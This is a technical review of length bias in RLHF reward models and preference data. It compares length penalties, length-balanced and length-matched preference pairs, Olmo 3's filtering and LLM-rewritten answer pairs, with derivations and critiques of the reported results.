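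Training on quality alone raised Qwen3-4B's score on Arena-Hard's hard prompts by 5.4 points, but by only 1.6 after correcting for length. QGLAS still scored highest after the correction, at 17.3, followed by GRLC at 16.9 and training on quality alone at 16.6. GR³ scored 14.1, below the untrained model's 15.0. The uncertainty ranges for QGLAS and quality-only training overlap, so there is no good evidence that QGLAS improves on training without length control.

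Weng and colleagues also ran GR³ under different conditions from the original experiments. They used the group's median score instead of a reference answer's, which keeps rewards from bunching near 1, and they did not divide by the standard deviation. These differences probably explain why they needed an $\alpha$ of 0.3, more than 200 times the value Li and colleagues used for chat. Li and colleagues' rule for choosing $\alpha$ would have allowed at least 0.6 here, but at 0.6 GR³ kept only 45.4% of the quality gain, so the rule is not a reliable safeguard outside the original setup.

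Each method's developers also ran the tests that favoured it. Li and colleagues showed that GR³ outperformed ordinary GRPO and other length penalties, and Weng and colleagues showed that QGLAS outperformed GR³ and GRLC. A model always judged quality in the chat comparisons that needed a judge. People might value the detail that a method removed more or less than GPT-4.1 did.

Preserving the signs of the advantages accounted for only part of QGLAS's benefit. When Weng and colleagues replaced the adaptive strength $\lambda_g$ with a constant, Qwen3-4B kept only 82.0% of its gain, even though no sign could flip. The model kept 87.9% when they moved the bonus from the advantage back to the reward, and 74.6% when they allowed bonuses for short answers with negative advantages.

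QGLAS worked about as well with the two kinds of model judge as with the learned reward model, keeping 99.4% of the gain with both judges while shortening responses by 28% to 29%. Weng and colleagues did not train the rival methods with the judges' rewards. Stronger settings reduced quality. When QGLAS shortened responses by 46%, it kept 74.1% of Qwen3-4B's gain, compared with 53.5% for GRLC at 47% and 45.4% for GR³ at 49%.

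## Preference data balanced by length

Length penalties correct a reward model that has already learned to favour long answers. Length balancing changes the preference data before reward model training. Developers drop pairs until the longer answer wins as often as it loses, then train the reward model and the policy as usual. They don't have to choose a penalty per token, because the labels determine how strong the correction is. But developers can't tell from the labels whether longer answers won because judges like length or because those answers were better, so balancing can also remove a preference that people had good reasons for.

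### How to balance a dataset

Singhal and colleagues balanced WebGPT, Stack and RLCD in bins 10 tokens wide. The procedure has five steps:

1. For each pair, calculate how many tokens longer the longer answer is.
2. Group pairs with similar differences into bins, such as 20–29 tokens.
3. In each bin, count how often the longer answer won and how often it lost.
4. Drop pairs at random from the more common outcome until the two counts are equal.
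5. Train the reward model on the remaining pairs with the usual loss.

Suppose the bin for 20–29 tokens holds 48 pairs, and the longer answer won 30 of them. Balancing drops 12 of those 30 pairs, which leaves 18 wins and 18 losses for the longer answer. A reward model that always picks the longer answer would be right on 62.5% of the pairs before balancing and 50% after.

If the longer answer won a share $p$ of the pairs in a bin, with $p$ above one half, balancing keeps $2(1-p)$ of those pairs. The longer answer won 63.1% of RLCD's pairs, so balancing keeps at most 74% of that dataset. The limits for Stack and WebGPT are 81% and 89%. Balancing keeps fewer pairs than these limits if the shorter answer won more often in some bins.

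*ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same procedure to the chatbot ChatGLM and reports that narrower bins reduce length bias more. For example, a wide bin might hold 100 pairs that differ by about 10 tokens, of which the longer answer won 50, and 100 pairs that differ by about 90 tokens, of which it won 70. The longer answer won 120 of the 200 pairs, so balancing drops 40 of those 120 at random. Afterwards it wins about 40% of the pairs that differ by 10 tokens and 61% of those that differ by 90. The reward model can still learn to favour much longer answers, and it can now also learn to penalise slightly longer ones. Very narrow bins waste data, though, because a bin where the longer answer won all three pairs, for instance, is discarded entirely.

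Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, use a softer version without bins. If the longer answer won a share $f$ of all pairs, they sample the data so that it wins a share

$$\hat f=\sigma\!\left(\frac{2f-1}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With $f=0.6$, a temperature of 1 lowers the share to 55% and a temperature of 2 lowers it to 52.5%. A temperature of 0.5 changes almost nothing, and one of 0.1 raises the share to 88%, so a careless setting makes the imbalance worse.

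Zhang and colleagues also added a length term to the reward model's loss. Their results, as judged by language models, got worse when they removed both the balancing and the length term, and also when they set only the length term to zero. Partial balancing alone was therefore not enough in their setting, but they don't report testing the length term without balancing.

### What a reward model learns from balanced pairs

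Bayes' rule gives the effect of balancing on the reward. Take a bin where the longer answer won a share $p$ of the pairs. Balancing keeps every pair that the longer answer lost and a fraction $(1-p)/p$ of the pairs it won. For any one pair in the bin, let $\ell$ be the log-odds that the longer answer wins, which is the logarithm of its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. In the balanced data, the log-odds become

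$$\ell'=\ell+\log\frac{1-p}{p}=\ell-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds equal the difference between the two answers' scores. A reward model that fits the balanced data perfectly therefore lowers the longer answer's score relative to the shorter one's by $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ in every pair in the bin. This reduction is 0.405 at $p=0.6$ and 0.511 for the bin with 30 wins and 18 losses.

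Fithian and Hastie (2014), in *Local case-control sampling*, derive this shift for logistic regression and show that it holds even when the share of examples kept varies with their features, as it does here from bin to bin. They drop examples to save computation, so they subtract the shift after fitting the model. Developers who balance by length want the shift, so they leave it in.

Balancing acts like a length penalty inside the reward model. Whether the penalty is justified depends on why the longer answers won. Suppose the answers in a bin are equally good, but judges who like length pick the longer one 60% of the time. The log-odds of the longer answer winning are 0.405 before balancing and zero afterwards, so the reward model correctly scores the two answers equally.

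If the judges have no such bias, and the longer answers won 60% of the time because they more often included a step that the shorter ones left out, balancing creates a bias against length. For two equally good answers, balancing lowers the log-odds that the longer one wins from zero to −0.405, so the reward model gives it only a 40% chance of winning. Even a longer answer that people would prefer 55% of the time scores 0.2 points below the shorter one.

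Preference labels can't show which of these cases applies. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) proves this for any attribute that judges might favour. If we raise the reward for the attribute and lower every judge's assumed bias towards it by the same amount, the probability of every judgement stays the same, so someone has to decide how much of the preference counts as quality.

Ferrara and colleagues add a bias term to the DPO loss instead of dropping pairs. By the derivation above, setting this term to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ would have the same effect as balancing without losing any data, but training can also settle on a smaller value. They tested the method on MultiPref, which holds 30,847 judgements from 227 human annotators. Answers at least 1.5 times as long as the alternative won about 73% of the time (log-odds of 0.99). The learned bias was 0.69–0.81, so full balancing would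 have required a bias 0.2 to 0.3 larger. The labels fit other values equally well, so the learned value reflects the choice to start training from the reference model with no bias term and does not measure how biased the annotators were.

Balancing preference data by length removes the overall association between a response's length and whether it is preferred, including any part that comes from correctness. Fein and colleagues set a narrower goal for reward models on school maths, that length should not affect the reward when two responses are equally correct.

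A real reward model can only approximate the shifts that balancing requires, because it scores each answer separately. If the longer answer won 60% of pairs that differ by 100 tokens and also 60% of pairs that differ by 200, balancing requires a shift of −0.405 in both bins. But if every extra 100 tokens lowers an answer's score by 0.405 points, an extra 200 tokens lowers it by 0.81. Fithian and Hastie warn that when a model can't represent the true pattern, dropping examples based on their outcome can also change what it learns about other features. In their invented example about diet and disease, the estimated effect of eating oatmeal switches from harmful to protective. Balancing for length could similarly change how a reward model weighs features unrelated to length.

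### Results on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD

Singhal and colleagues compared balancing with two other changes to the preference data. Random pairing enlarged each dataset by 25%, adding pairs whose chosen answer lost its original comparison and whose rejected answer is a winning answer to a different prompt. To rank these pairs correctly, a reward model has to distinguish answers that address the prompt from answers that don't. For confidence-based truncation, the researchers trained one reward model, then trained another on the roughly half of the pairs for which the first model's predictions were least confident.

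The cells below give each reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs and the correlation between reward and length, measured as before.

| Preference data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70.0%, 0.55 | 80.0%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| With random pairing | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80.0%, 0.43 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |

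Balancing made the correlation slightly negative on WebGPT and Stack but barely changed it on RLCD. Accuracy fell by 7 to 9 points on every dataset. Some of that loss is expected, because the researchers did not change the held-out pairs, and the longer answer is still the preferred one in most of those. On WebGPT, a rule that always picks the longer answer is right 55.7% of the time, so the balanced model does worse than the rule and barely better than guessing. The balanced model beats the rule by about 2 points on Stack and by 10 on RLCD.

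Lower accuracy alone doesn't show whether balancing removed a bias or a useful signal. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish a successful correction from an overcorrection. An evaluator also has to examine the answers a policy generates after training on the corrected reward.

For the policies, each cell gives mean answer length in tokens and the win rate against ordinary PPO, as judged by AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators.

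| Training | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Ordinary PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Balanced by length | no result | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| With random pairing | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

On Stack, the policy trained on balanced data wrote shorter answers than the SFT model, yet the simulated annotators preferred it to ordinary PPO 57% of the time. Any bias they had towards length would have worked against it. Ordinary PPO's answers nearly always reached the 256-token limit, so many were probably cut off, which may have helped the shorter answers. But the policy trained with random pairing also wrote up to the limit and was preferred to ordinary PPO 58% of the time, so a better reward model could improve on ordinary PPO without that advantage. Singhal and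 colleagues suggest that Stack may have other features that are easy to learn once length no longer predicts the winner.

Balancing did less on RLCD, where answers grew from 59 to 82 tokens and the judges preferred ordinary PPO, leaving the balanced policy with a 44% win rate. The length penalty had produced the same win rate with answers of only 72 tokens. For WebGPT, Singhal and colleagues report no policy trained on balanced data. They put a dash in its place, which elsewhere in their results marks a run whose reward failed to rise. Such a failure would not be surprising, since a reward model that is right 52.6% of the time gives the policy little to learn from.

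Random pairing lowered the reward model's correlation with length by between a third and a half without reducing its accuracy. It probably counteracts length bias, though it doesn't target length, because winning answers tend to be longer than losing ones and the added pairs label winning answers as rejected. On WebGPT, random pairing cut the mean length from 230 tokens to 139 with no significant loss in win rate. On RLCD, however, the policy wrote longer answers than under ordinary PPO, even though its reward model was less correlated with length. Truncation was the least successful of the three methods. It shortened WebGPT answers to 141 tokens but lowered the win rate on two datasets, and on RLCD it changed almost nothing.

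### When balancing overshoots

*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) did obtain a policy from balanced WebGPT data, using Vicuna-7B instead of Llama-7B. Its answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 for the SFT model and 261 for a policy trained with an ordinary reward model. With GPT-4o as judge, the balanced policy won 25% of comparisons against the ordinary-reward policy and lost 45%, while the SFT model won 16% and lost 50%. The balanced policy therefore did better than the SFT model against the same opponent, with answers more than a third shorter.

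The derivation predicts a drop below the SFT model's length when some of the longer answers won on merit. In Bu and colleagues' test, the balanced reward model's scores correlated with length at −0.11. On Stack, the outputs of Singhal and colleagues' policy shrank from 203 tokens to 148 with a correlation of −0.09. A faint preference for shorter answers can evidently add up over many PPO updates. Bu and colleagues used a KL coefficient of 0.007, compared with Singhal and colleagues' 0.04, which may also have let their policy move further from the SFT model.

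Bu and colleagues argue that balancing fails because it treats every prompt alike. They divide their data into a length-sensitive part, meant to represent prompts that call for detail, and a length-neutral part, where a direct answer is enough. The balanced reward model picked the wrong answer in 44.3% of length-sensitive pairs, compared with 19.5% for the ordinary model. In length-neutral pairs, it picked the wrong answer 37.2% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the ordinary model.

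These failure rates follow partly from how the pairs are classified. Bu and colleagues call a pair length-neutral if the shorter answer won and length-sensitive otherwise. The prompt doesn't affect the classification, so one prompt could appear in both groups with different answers. A reward model that always picked the longer answer would fail on every length-neutral pair and no length-sensitive one. Any correction that weakens a preference for length will therefore tend to lower the failure rate on length-neutral pairs and raise it on length-sensitive ones, even if it removes only bias. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) divides its test data in the same way under plainer names, and points out that a length-biased model trivially scores well when the chosen answer is the longer one.

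Overall accuracy, a fairer measure, fell from 62.2% to 59.1%. Even that comparison needs some caution, because no single mix of the two groups makes their failure rates consistent with all the accuracies that Bu and colleagues report.

The comparison of policies is less circular because the policies write new answers, while the labels record only which answer won an earlier comparison on the same prompt. The table gives wins and losses against the policy trained with the ordinary reward model, as judged by GPT-4o and excluding ties.

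| Policy | Mean tokens | All prompts | Length-sensitive | Length-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 198 | 16% to 50% | 12% to 52% | 20% to 48% |
| Balanced data | 125 | 25% to 45% | 20% to 56% | 30% to 34% |
| Two-output reward (*ODIN*) | 206 | 28% to 31% | 26% to 40% | 30% to 22% |
| Prompt-dependent reward | 228 | 37% to 28% | 40% to 30% | 34% to 26% |

The balanced policy lost far more often than it won on prompts where people had chosen the longer answer, and won about as often as it lost on the others. This fits the argument that balancing removes useful detail, but the sample appears to be small. Every percentage for the two groups is a multiple of 2, which would fit 50 prompts in each. The balanced policy would then have 10 wins and 28 losses in the first group and 15 wins and 17 losses in the second, and the difference between the groups could still be chance. GPT-4o may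 also have favoured the longer answers because they were longer.

Bu and colleagues' alternative, Adaptive Length Bias Mitigation (ALBM), gives the reward model three outputs. One scores quality, and training pushes its correlation with length towards zero. Another scores length. The third reads only the prompt and decides how much the length score should count:

$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{quality}}(x,y)+w(x)\,r_{\text{length}}(x,y)$$

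If $w(x)$ is 0.1 for a question about a capital city and 0.8 for a request for repair instructions, a one-point lead in the length score adds 0.1 points to the reward for the first and 0.8 for the second. ALBM reached 63.2% accuracy on the WebGPT pairs, a point above the ordinary reward model, and its scores were almost uncorrelated with length. Its policy wrote 228 tokens on average, winning 37% of comparisons and losing 28%. If GPT-4o judged only about 100 prompts, though, that lead could easily be noise.

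### Why length bias can survive balancing

In balanced data, length alone no longer predicts which answer won. But length can still help a reward model predict the winner once the model accounts for content.

Suppose judges add 0.5 to the log-odds of whichever answer is longer. In half of the pairs, the longer answer's content is much better, which adds 2 to its log-odds, and in the other half it is much worse, which subtracts 2. The longer answer wins 92% of the pairs where it is better and 18% of those where it is worse, or 55% overall. Balancing the data so that longer answers win exactly half of the pairs lowers their log-odds by only 0.21. A reward model that accurately scores content still learns to give longer answers 0.29 extra points. When differences in content are large in most pairs, a bias towards length seldom changes the winner, so the win rate understates the bias.

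This works in the opposite direction from the case where longer answers won on merit. Balancing can correct too little or too much, and the share of wins isn't enough to tell which.

Singhal and colleagues offer a different explanation. They found that the margin between the two answers' scores grew large in only a minority of easy pairs, mostly ones that the longer answer had won. Balancing equalizes the number of wins and losses for longer answers, but some pairs remain easier to learn than others. If the remaining wins share obvious features, such as more detail, while the losses have no pattern that the model can detect, the model may still learn mostly from the wins.

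Two retraining experiments on RLCD fit this account. When the researchers removed the pairs with margins near zero, the pattern stayed much the same, which suggests that a small part of the data is enough to teach the preference for length. When they removed the easy pairs instead, the model's margins bunched more tightly around zero, as they had on WebGPT. The model had less it could learn, and it did not replace the preference for length with a better-founded one. Singhal and colleagues do not show the same analysis for balanced data, so the link to balancing is plausible but untested.

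A reward model can favour longer answers even when the chosen answers in its training data are shorter on average. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a Skywork preference dataset of about 80,000 pairs. Including prompts, the chosen answers averaged 623 tokens and the rejected ones 707. The model's scores still correlated with length at 0.533 on RM-Bench, a test set for reward models. The researchers conclude that training with the Bradley-Terry loss itself readily produces a preference for length.

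The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. Nobody had balanced this dataset pair by pair, and a few very long rejected answers could raise the average length of rejected answers even if the longer answer won most comparisons. The longer answers in RM-Bench may also be better. None of the tested methods brought the correlation below 0.468, not even ALBM, which had brought it close to zero in Bu and colleagues' own test on WebGPT. Either the bias is very hard to remove, or much of the correlation comes from content that deserves a higher reward.

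Neutrality to length on one dataset also doesn't guarantee neutrality on another. Bu and colleagues tested their reward models on RM-static, a set of dialogue comparisons from Anthropic's data. The balanced model's scores had a slight negative correlation with length on WebGPT but a correlation of 0.32 on RM-static. That was still about half the ordinary model's 0.66, and accuracy was almost the same for both models, at 63.3% and 63.4%. On Stack, balancing brought the correlation close to zero but lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 54.2%.

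### Balanced data in a deployed chatbot

Hou and colleagues provide some evidence from human judges, rather than simulated annotators or GPT-4o, on whether people like what a policy learns from balanced data. They collected 221,866 human comparisons for ChatGLM, balanced them by length and trained a 32-billion-parameter policy with PPO. For each of 400 Chinese instructions, two annotators compared the policy's answer with the SFT model's. The PPO model won 30% of comparisons, lost 15% and tied 55%. Its lead was widest in creative writing (40% to 8%) and almost absent in maths (16% to 14%).

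Despite the balancing, this policy's answers grew to an average of 380 tokens, compared with 306 for the SFT model. In a 6-billion-parameter version trained with PPO, answers shortened from 255 tokens to 237. Hou and colleagues also trained both sizes with DPO, using their reward model to help construct the pairs. Those answers grew more, to 411 tokens for the larger model and 428 for the smaller one. The researchers acknowledge that they could not remove every bias from the reward model, and suspect that longer answers explain some of the gains in creative writing when GPT-4 was the judge.

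People preferred the 32-billion-parameter policy, which shows that a system trained on length-balanced data can become more helpful. The improvement can't be credited to balancing, though, because Hou and colleagues also subtracted the reward of a reference answer and mixed in supervised training to preserve older skills, and they report no run on unbalanced data.

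## Preference pairs matched in length

Developers match preference pairs in length by keeping only pairs whose two answers are about equally long, or by rewriting answers until they are. A dataset that is only length-balanced can still contain pairs in which one answer is 500 tokens longer than the other, as long as longer answers win as often as they lose. A reward model trained on matched pairs can't use length to predict the winner. But it also gets no evidence about how much length should count, so any preference for length that it had before training can survive.

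### Why matched pairs leave the value of length open

Suppose a reward model's score is a quality term plus a fixed amount $v$ for every token:

$$r(x,y)=q(x,y)+v\,\mathrm{len}(y)$$

Zhang and colleagues split the reward in the same way for their length term. For a pair with chosen answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, the Bradley-Terry loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(q(x,y_w)-q(x,y_l)+v\big(\mathrm{len}(y_w)-\mathrm{len}(y_l)\big)\Big)$$

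If both answers have 200 tokens, $v$ is multiplied by zero and doesn't affect the loss. When the chosen answer is 0.8 higher in quality, the loss is 0.37 whether $v$ is 0.002, 0 or −0.002. These three reward models fit the data equally well, but their scores differ when the policy produces a 200-token answer and a 400-token answer of equal quality. The first scores the longer answer 0.4 points higher, the second scores them the same, and the third scores the longer one 0.4 points lower.

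Because the labels don't determine $v$, its value depends on the network's starting weights, on what the underlying language model already associates with good text, and on any regularization that pulls weights towards zero. Ferrara and colleagues prove more generally that adding a function to the reward changes none of the predicted judgements if the function has the same value for both answers in every pair. In perfectly matched data, length is such a function. Balancing, by contrast, keeps pairs of unequal length and shifts their log-odds, so it pushes $v$ towards a particular value.

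In practice, matched pairs can still differ slightly in length, and these small gaps carry little information about $v$. In a logistic regression, the information grows with the square of the length difference, so a pair that differs by 50 tokens carries a hundredth as much as an equally uncertain pair that differs by 500. A reward model can still learn a strong length preference from small gaps if there are many of them. If the longer answer wins 60% of the pairs that differ by 50 tokens, and quality explains none of this, the best-fitting $v$ is $0.405/50$, or 0.0081 points per token. A reward model that extended this slope to a 500-token gap would add 4 points for length alone. Developers can guard against this by balancing the pairs that remain after matching.

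Pairs of similar length are also useful for testing for length bias. Ferrara and colleagues measured how accurately trained policies predicted human labels on two sets of pairs: those in which one answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the other, and the rest. After ordinary DPO, accuracy was 13 points higher on the unequal pairs for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 9 points higher for one with 8 billion. With their bias term, the difference shrank to 0–2 points for the smaller model and 3–5 points for the larger. Some difference could remain even without length bias, since answers of unequal length may also differ more in quality and be easier to rank.

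### What matching throws away

Four invented pairs show what a cap of 100 tokens on the length difference would do.

| Prompt | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Difference | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | "Canberra" plus unrequested history, 150 tokens | "Canberra", 5 tokens | 145 | No |
| Replacing an inner tube | All the steps, 400 tokens | Steps missing, 250 tokens | 150 | No |
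| Why the sky is blue, for a child | Simple account, 180 tokens | Account with a formula, 320 tokens | 140 | No |
| Replacing an inner tube | Steps in the right order, 260 tokens | Steps in the wrong order, 250 tokens | 10 | Yes |

The cap removes the pair that rewards padding, but it also removes the pair showing that instructions need all their steps and the pair showing that a child needs a simpler explanation, even though the shorter answer won in the child's case. The remaining pair shows only that order matters.

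Length-matched data can still train a reward model to score complete answers higher, for example through pairs of 250-token answers in which one consists of steps and the other is partly filler. But the data never compares a complete answer with a shorter, incomplete one, even though the policy constantly has to choose between the two.

A fixed cap also changes the mix of prompts by dropping many that call for long answers. Two answers of under 100 tokens always pass, but two answers of about 1,000 tokens pass only if their lengths are within about 10% of each other. A cap relative to the answers' length would reduce this effect but allow larger gaps between long answers.

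### Filtering in Olmo 3 Instruct

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) used a 100-token cap in training Olmo 3 Instruct, an open model that answers without a hidden reasoning stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe the procedure. The preference stage used DPO, so there was no separate reward model and no PPO. Standard DPO derives an answer's score from the policy itself:

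$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen model it started from, and $y_t$ is the answer's $t$-th token. These scores replace a reward model's scores in the Bradley-Terry loss.

DPO sums the log-ratios over an answer's tokens, so length itself affects the score. If the log-ratio is 0.01 for every token and $\beta$ is 0.1, a 400-token answer scores 0.4 and a 200-token answer scores 0.2, although the policy has changed equally per token on both. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, describes replacing the sum with the mean over tokens, which gives the two answers the same score. Matching the answers' lengths has a similar effect, because two sums over the same number of tokens differ only if their means differ. Taking the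 mean doesn't change which answers are labeled as chosen, so if those are mostly long, the policy can still learn to write long answers.

In both of Ettinger and colleagues' main sources of preference pairs, the chosen answers tended to be longer. In one, GPT-4.1 judged answers from several models, and such judges tend to prefer longer answers. The other used no judge but took the chosen answer from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion, and larger models write longer answers. The length difference exceeded 538 tokens in a fifth of the judged pairs and 564 tokens in a fifth of the others, both more than five times the eventual cap.

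*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which introduced the method of pairing a larger model's answers with a smaller one's, found that length was less of a problem. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave answers about 200 characters longer than training on labels based on model size. However, the two models in that recipe were much closer in size, at 3 billion and 1.5 billion parameters (slides by Geng and Lambert, *Research in the Wild*, 2026). Answers probably differ more in length when the models differ more in size.

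The team applied the cap only to single-turn chat and multi-turn conversations because they had found longer answers useful for reasoning tasks. They also tried other cutoffs and picked the best-performing model for each. To choose among these models, they weighed benchmark scores against length and ran informal "vibe tests" of the answers.

Length control substantially shortened the answers after DPO. It also lowered scores on benchmarks where extra length helps, particularly the maths tests MATH and AIME. In the vibe tests, the team almost uniformly preferred the shorter, more direct model and decided to put usability first. Their preference is much weaker evidence than a blind comparison by outside raters, because they developed the model themselves and published no protocol for the tests.

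These losses are relative to DPO without length control. The preference stage still raised maths scores considerably over the SFT model. Each cell below gives scores after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled win rates, with a model judging the responses.

| Benchmark | Olmo 3 Instruct 7B | Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 65.1 → 79.6 → 87.3 | 74.4 → 86.6 → 93.4 |
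| AIME 2024 | 6.7 → 23.5 → 44.3 | 12.7 → 35.2 → 67.8 |
| AlpacaEval | 21.8 → 43.3 → 40.9 | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 |

More surprisingly, the team reports that the length-controlled model ended up stronger than the uncorrected one after the last stage, reinforcement learning on maths, code and general chat. Of the two DPO models that entered this stage, the uncorrected one had the best average score, while the length-controlled one scored slightly lower but did better in the vibe tests. The length-controlled model then improved more steadily on most benchmarks, and the uncorrected model showed signs of instability earlier.

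Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that a concise model makes better use of a fixed limit on response length, which was 8,000 tokens for the 7B model, because a verbose model may run out of room before it finishes a hard problem. If they are right, a run with a much larger limit might not show the benefit.

A length filter may also conflict with another of the team's findings, that DPO works best when the chosen answer is much better than the rejected one. In their development runs, adding weak models to the pool and taking the worst answer as the rejected one raised the average benchmark score from 55.4 to 57.4. But weak models' answers tend to be shorter, so a cap on the length difference can remove some of the pairs that differ most in quality. Applying the cap only to chat data limits that loss.

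Geng and Lambert list length bias among the "unstudied data details" that the team ran into. They recall a model that did better on hallucination tests but seemed to hallucinate more in ordinary use, and they attribute the discrepancy to length bias. Matching lengths doesn't remove other unwanted signals from the pairs, because answers of the same length can still differ in content. Ai2 (2026) describes how the interpretability company Goodfire traced part of a rise in Olmo's compliance with harmful requests to pairs in which the chosen answer encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it.

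### Rewriting answers to match

Rewriting answers creates new length-matched pairs, so a developer can keep prompts whose original answers were very different in length, which filtering would discard. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (2025, presented at AAAI in 2026), Kim, Oh and Lee used GPT-4o-mini to make two kinds of rewrite.

A content-fixed rewrite changes an answer's length and is meant to keep its meaning. GPT-4o-mini adds or removes filler, repeats or merges sentences, paraphrases, or changes the format to try to match the length of the other answer in the pair. A length-fixed rewrite keeps the length and changes the content, for instance by removing details or replacing a fact.

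Two answers count as "the same length" if they fall in the same one of five bins, with boundaries at 41, 98, 204 and 377 tokens, so a 100-token answer can be matched with a 200-token one. The difference can be far larger in the top bin, which runs to 5,220 tokens, although only about 5.6% of answers exceed 512 tokens.

Kim, Oh and Lee started from a collection of 699,000 preference pairs. They kept those in which the chosen answer was longer and fell into a different bin, left out the most extreme gaps, and sampled 50,000 of the rest. For each answer in a pair, GPT-4o-mini then wrote several versions. To find the pairs that length had decided, the researchers set the original labels aside and scored the answers with a model based on OpenLLaMA-3B. They counted how often its preference reversed when a content-fixed rewrite replaced one of the two answers:

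$$F=\frac{\text{number of reversed preferences}}{\text{number of comparisons with rewrites}}$$

A pair counts as length-biased if $F$ is above 0.5. For example, suppose answer A has 300 tokens and answer B has 120. A′ is A shortened to about B's length, and B′ is B extended to about A's. The scores below are invented.

| Comparison | Scores | Preference reversed? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, the original pair | 1.4 and 1.0 | |
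| First A′ (115 tokens) and B | 0.7 and 1.0 | Yes |
| Second A′ (125 tokens) and B | 0.8 and 1.0 | Yes |
| A and first B′ (290 tokens) | 1.4 and 1.6 | Yes |
| A and second B′ (310 tokens) | 1.4 and 1.3 | No |

Three of the four comparisons reverse the preference, so $F=0.75$ and the pair counts as biased. The researchers then keep the comparisons that caused a reversal and label B as the chosen answer over both versions of A′, although A had beaten B in the original pair. They also add pairs in which A is chosen over A″, a length-fixed rewrite of A whose content is meant to be worse. The intended ranking, from worst to best, is A″, then A and A′ tied, then B.

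The test flagged 23,651 of 49,861 pairs, or 47%. After deduplication, there were 412,286 training pairs, about half from each kind of rewrite.

The new labels depend heavily on the scoring model. If its scores depended only on length, A′ and B would be nearly tied and about half the comparisons would reverse by chance. Consistent reversals mean the model scores B higher once the lengths match, either because of B's content or because of something else the rewrite changed. No person checked whether B was the better answer. If the model's scores reflect content quality poorly, the procedure can replace a correct human label with a wrong one.

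### Results with rewritten pairs

Kim, Oh and Lee fine-tuned an existing reward model, also built on OpenLLaMA-3B, on the new pairs. They tested it on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, and on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had chosen an answer at least two length bins shorter than the other. Random guessing would score 50% on every row.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
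|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, average | 48.6% | 50.6% |
| RewardBench, ordinary chat | 71.8% | 49.1% |
| RewardBench, safety | 33.4% | 52.9% |
| Arena pairs won by the much shorter answer | 24.9% | 49.3% |

The last row shows that the reward model largely stopped preferring long answers. It doesn't show that the model learned what people valued in the short ones, because random guessing would do as well. The performance that Kim, Oh and Lee describe as more balanced across the categories is around chance, and the model lost what skill it had on ordinary chat.

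They also report that the average score rose from 25.0% to 27.6% on the harder RewardBench 2, where guessing among four answers gives 25%. But the original model's five category scores average 29.3%, not 25.0%, so this looks like a loss.

The policies did better than these accuracies suggest. The researchers trained OpenLLaMA-3B with PPO and compared its answers with those of Llama-2-7B-chat on AlpacaEval, using only a model as judge. The length-controlled win rate was 19.0% with the original reward model, and 36.1% and 37.2% with two reward models trained on rewritten pairs. Raw win rates also rose, from 28.5% to 30.7% and 32.6%, while mean length fell from 2,048 to about 1,100. The policies ranked in the same order against two newer Llama models, although all the win rates were much lower.

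The rise in the raw win rate is the most encouraging of these results because it came with much shorter answers. But PPO with the original reward model had not made answers longer than the SFT model's, which averaged 2,061. The new reward models cut answers to about half that length, so they did more than undo lengthening caused by RLHF.

Matched pairs alone do not explain this. One possible cause is the difference between original and rewritten text. In the pairs where B beats A′ or A beats A″, the winner is an original answer and the loser is GPT-4o-mini's rewrite. The rewrite wins only in the pairs where B′ beats A. A reward model could get most of these pairs right by recognizing GPT-4o-mini's style, and a policy trained to avoid that style might well write less.

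### When a rewrite changes more than length

A language model asked to change one property of a text usually changes others too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to make the reviews begin with a consonant and change nothing else. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6 and stayed at −5.6 after a second rewrite restored the initial vowel, so the gain came from correcting the typos.

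Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite each text twice and compare the two rewrites. To measure the effect of length on a long answer $y$, one would shorten it to $S(y)$, lengthen the result again to $L(S(y))$, and compute

$$\delta=R\big(x,L(S(y))\big)-R\big(x,S(y)\big)$$

Both texts have been through GPT-4o, so corrected typos and tidier formatting should affect both scores and cancel out. Bharadwaj and colleagues took a simpler form of this precaution. With double rewriting, length had a much smaller measured effect on several leading reward models than in a simple comparison of long and short answers. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias may come from how researchers measure it.

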